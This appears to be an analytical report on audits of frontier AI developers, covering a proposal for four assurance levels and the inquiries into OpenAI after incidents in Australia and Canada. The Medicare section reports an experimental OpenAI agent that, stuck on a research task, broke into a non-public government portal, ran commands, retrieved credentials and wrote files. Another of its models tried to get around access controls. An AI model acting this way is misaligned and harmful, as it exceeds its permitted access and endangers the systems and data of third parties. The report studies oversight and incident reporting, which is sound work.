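Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no generally accepted standard yet. In the most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. For example, the main public product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is much more dangerous.

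They also want auditors to know how staff produced the documents that auditors read and what incentives those staff had, which would help an auditor looking for softened warnings.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditor can see, and how much the auditor has to trust the company. The paper describes its own cost estimates as very uncertain.

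| Level | Time and cost | Evidence relevant to communication | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organization chart; the company's written statements; interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs; escalation logs; release checklists; decision records; interviews across several departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
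| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous access to internal communications about safety; interviews with all relevant staff; major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; several independent audit teams; interviews at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

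The fictional break-in case shows how much the level matters. In that case, a result logged on March 3 dropped out between the March 9 memo and the committee's March 12 minutes.

A level 1 auditor would ask who receives dangerous results and be told, correctly, that the safety committee does. The auditor might also read the minutes, but would largely take the company's account at face value and probably report no problem. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

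Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can properly test whether escalation works. The auditor could look for the March 3 result in the committee's papers and find it missing, though a purely random sample of findings would probably not include that result. The auditor might still learn of the problem by interviewing the head of evaluation.

The paper's sample conclusion for level 2 includes a confirmation that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". An auditor could write this about the fictional company after checking only that the committee met and the chief executive signed. The auditor should also have to confirm that the committee received every result it was supposed to consider.

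At level 3, the auditor could read the memo on March 9, see on March 12 that the committee hadn't discussed it, and ask why before the release. This is the first level at which the audit might prevent harm instead of explaining it later. But if auditors regularly catch lost warnings, managers may rely on the auditors, who would then be assessing a process that works partly because of their own interventions.

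Level 4 is for a company that might be actively deceiving its auditors. It would apply if someone had deleted the March 3 log or rewritten the minutes. The paper suggests paying employees who disclose unreported computing power or theft. A similar reward could be offered for disclosing hidden warnings, but it might also attract weak claims.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Much of the difficulty lies in technical problems, such as proving that a company hasn't trained a secret model. Reading safety messages and interviewing staff require no new technology, so a developer could allow a level 3 test of its internal communication long before a full level 3 audit is possible.

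METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic came close to level 2 in time and access but addressed a much narrower question. An Illinois audit could reach level 2 if the auditor obtained decision records and interviews, but it could be little more than level 1 if the company interpreted "materials" narrowly.

### Objections to the proposal

Cost is probably the weakest objection to auditing the companies these laws cover. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them 0.2% of its revenue. That estimate looks plausible, because Apollo's six people at OpenAI would put in two person-years if they worked full time for four months, and that would cost $1 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. Brundage and colleagues say automation could lower the price, but that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. They also worry that voluntary audits would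 put careful companies at a disadvantage, because only those companies would pay for them.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an auditor with deep access could leak valuable designs or have them stolen. The paper proposes borrowing methods from company mergers, where a separate team reads sensitive files in a closed environment, and making auditors legally liable for leaks. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on such terms.

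Those measures protect trade secrets but don't address a company's fear of lawsuits. A well-documented finding that managers ignored a warning would be very useful to anyone suing the company. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests when the state holds them, but the exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy. Companies may therefore be more willing to give auditors model weights than a manager's emails. The paper recommends limited legal protection for good-faith auditing, though too much protection could deprive injured people of evidence they need.

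There may also be too few qualified auditors. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and an auditor with only a few possible clients can't easily avoid depending on one of them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. They also suggest that accounting firms, law firms and specialist AI groups work together. Audits of communication should be easier to staff than audits of models, because an experienced accountant can check whether a memo reached a committee and needs a technical specialist mainly to judge which memos were important.

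Several of the paper's authors work at organizations that carry out these assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some stake in the answer. According to the paper, being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim in it.

The last objection is that audits may give false comfort. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed, and the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor promised much less. Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state its assurance level and what it left out, and they want conclusions withdrawn when the facts behind them change. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would work to government-approved standards and could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Their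 model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies.

These safeguards would help careful readers, but a headline about a developer passing an independent safety audit probably wouldn't mention the level. Brundage and colleagues call level 1 work an audit, though they concede that it wouldn't count as one under some other industries' standards. Calling it a review would be safer. The Illinois Act doesn't require a report to state a level, so in 2028 readers will have to work out from the description of the auditor's methods whether anyone compared the test logs with the committee's papers.

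## Government inquiries after incidents in Australia and Canada

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, but governments can already question a developer after an incident. US federal bodies can demand OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. In Australia, ministers and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about a breach of a government website in June 2026. The company also faced questions in Canada after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

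### The breach of the Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of one of the breaches. The company was training and testing an experimental model, not meant for release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and, on June 18, discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate data on Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

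OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face attack. It also found activity at three other Australian agencies, some of it much less serious. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for instance, the model tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material it downloaded appears to have been public.

### Who knew, and when

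Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the Medicare portal, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on November 23 after a senator requested them. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on these documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The date of Sam Altman's meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian article based on Guardian Australia's reporting. The dates on which the agency contacted Australia's signals intelligence service and OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a compilation of press reports.

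| Australian time (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, around 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal (still June 18 in the United States) |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| September 1 | Altman meets Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and does not mention the breach |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public |
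| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check |
| September 14 | The agency's head of information security tells its other technology executives about a possible vulnerability |
| September 15 | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About September 19 | News of the breach has reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
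| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details, and OpenAI briefs officials |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done. That was a monitoring failure, and better reporting lines wouldn't have helped unless someone had noticed an alert in June. The remaining 29 days or more were a matter of communication, because the security team had recorded the incident but the government still hadn't heard about it.

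The documents contain far more information about the government than about OpenAI, because a minister can release her own department's messages but doesn't have OpenAI's. They give the minute at which a government team in Canberra found an email. For OpenAI, the timeline gives only a date by which the security team had documented the breach, and no date on which that team told an executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board.

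The missing dates matter because of the September 1 meeting. If Altman knew about the breach by then, he chose not to tell the deputy prime minister of the country concerned. If he didn't know, the company had failed to escalate the matter to its chief executive, even though its security team had documented a break-in at a foreign government's health agency at least twenty days earlier. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which it was. It could settle the question by producing the first message informing Altman of the breach.

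On August 26, two weeks after the security team documented the Medicare breach in Australia, OpenAI had also published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. An assessor would want to know whether the people who approved that report knew about the breach.

There were also delays within the government. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to see the email and four more days to confirm the vulnerability, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. This may be partly because of how OpenAI presented the breach. Its email announced a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for reports of flaws in the agency's systems. The email did say that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files. But the agency's security staff started by checking whether the flaw was real, as they would with any tip, and told their executives about "a potential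 vulnerability", a phrase that did not reveal that an AI agent had already broken in.

### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on October 6. He is the executive whose opinion about a safety review was in dispute in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

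He told the committee that the delay arose because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting the organizations affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said nobody had gone straight to ministers because staff saw a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

OpenAI spent four weeks establishing the facts before it notified Services Australia. A premature notice can cause alarm over nothing, but the five-paragraph notice OpenAI sent was still incomplete and apparently wrong on an important point. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that there was "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On September 28, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials. The company may have learned this after sending the notice, or the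 two statements may refer to different kinds of credentials. In either case, Services Australia needed to know early because it could have replaced any stolen credentials.

Kwon's second reason explains the choice of inbox better than it explains who was involved. At the hearing, the opposition MP Aaron Violi asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Within days, Antena 3 relayed a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final version. The use of AI matters little if the checking was careful. The lawyers' involvement matters more for a study of escalation, because it means the breach had become more than a technical matter inside OpenAI before September 10. The committee could ask when the lawyers first heard about the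 breach and whether they told any executives.

### Promises that the committee can check

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organizations immediately, even before it fully understood an incident, and then work through the details with them. He also said that the company monitors models in real time during tests. As a result, according to KBC, it had been able to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The 48 hours should be compared with 84 days if they began when the hack happened, or with 29 days if they began when OpenAI's staff recognized it. The alert was much faster in either case.

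One case isn't enough to judge whether the new practice works. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The committee could ask when OpenAI's staff identified each incident and when they notified the organization. OpenAI could leave out the organizations' names. With these dates, the committee could check whether Australia's wait was typical and whether OpenAI notified organizations faster after October.

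OpenAI said the review behind these notices was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search covers agent testing back to November 2025. The size of the search makes the slow discovery in August easier to understand, but it doesn't explain the delay after the security team had documented the breach.

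The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome. Parliament would need to specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. The EU's code does not specify this for its incident reports. If a 72-hour deadline had run from the day the security team documented the breach, the notice would have been due no later than August 15.

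### What a hearing can get from a foreign company

The committee questioned Kwon twelve days after Albanese disclosed the breach, much sooner than Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony. Kwon's answers are also public, so documents or other witnesses can later contradict them, as happened with the answer about AI and the email.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that Australia called on Altman to attend the committee's hearing, but OpenAI offered Kwon instead. OpenAI and Anthropic also did not attend a separate Senate hearing five days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). A parliamentary committee can normally summon people who are in the country, but it has little practical means of compelling an executive in San Francisco to attend. Kwon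 probably came to Sydney more because OpenAI has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the Australian government than because of any legal power.

Kwon was senior enough to make commitments for the company, but his seniority didn't make him a good witness on who told whom. He opened with an apology and had obviously prepared for the main questions. A member of the security team who documented the breach in August would probably have been less polished but more useful. The committee could also have asked OpenAI for the team's original write-up and its list of recipients, which would have been better evidence than either person's memory.

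Australia also had little evidence of its own to challenge Kwon with. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't reported it. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Gallagher said the government hadn't been confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials. Services Australia could confirm the flaw by testing its own server, but it depended on OpenAI for most of the account of what happened. Hugging Face, by contrast, had found its intruders itself and kept records that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's.

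The same weakness affects Anthropic's evidence. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. That is reassuring if the search was good. But OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of them, and the gap was found only when outside investigators tested the result. A committee can't run such a test during a hearing, but it could ask Anthropic to let an outside assessor do it.

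Albanese said the government's own inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and why Australian security agencies had missed the breach. Both questions are reasonable, but the possibility of charges gives the company's lawyers good reason to keep answers short. It could also discourage other developers from reporting breaches that nobody else has noticed. A mandatory reporting law would reduce this problem by making failure to report an offense too. In early October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. By December it had a task force and a rapid review under way, and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

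### The reports about Tumbler Ridge

The questions in Canada concern a possible warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Press reports afterward said that OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account beforehand and debated whether to contact the police. If that is right, they recognized a possible danger before anyone was hurt, whereas in the Australian case staff learned about the breach only after it had happened.

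An inquiry would then need to know who took part in the debate. If someone with the authority to contact the police judged the conversations insufficient to justify doing so, that person overruled the warning, and only a lower threshold might have changed the outcome. If nobody with that authority saw the conversations, the warning never reached anyone who could act on it. The inquiry would also need the record of the debate, the passages each participant had read, and the company's rule on contacting the police as it stood that day, since a version rewritten after the shooting would not help in judging the decision.

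Hindsight is a much greater problem here than in the Medicare case. After an attack, the public looks at one account knowing what its owner did, but staff saw that account before the attack, among thousands of others. Suppose a company flags 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and four of their owners later attack someone. If the company reported every account, the police would receive 5,000 names for each attacker. Even if staff could narrow the list to 200 accounts that included three of the attackers, the police would still investigate 197 people who were never going to attack anyone.

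An inquiry could correct for this by asking for other user accounts that staff had debated around the same time. If OpenAI had reported people whose messages were less alarming, its decision about this account would be hard to defend. If it had treated similar accounts the same way, the inquiry should examine the threshold as well as the people who applied it. The records of those accounts contain private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, so it would be better for a judge or coroner to examine them in confidence than for a committee to do so in public. Any criminal investigation or lawsuit could also delay their release.

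The remedy that Kwon promised in Sydney would be hard to apply to such cases. Telling an agency about a possible break-in on incomplete evidence does little harm, because the agency can check its own server, but reporting a person to the police on incomplete evidence could send armed officers to the home of an innocent person, such as someone writing a crime novel. A developer therefore needs a higher threshold for reporting people than for reporting breaches. It also needs a named person to apply that threshold and record the reasons for each decision, including decisions to do nothing.
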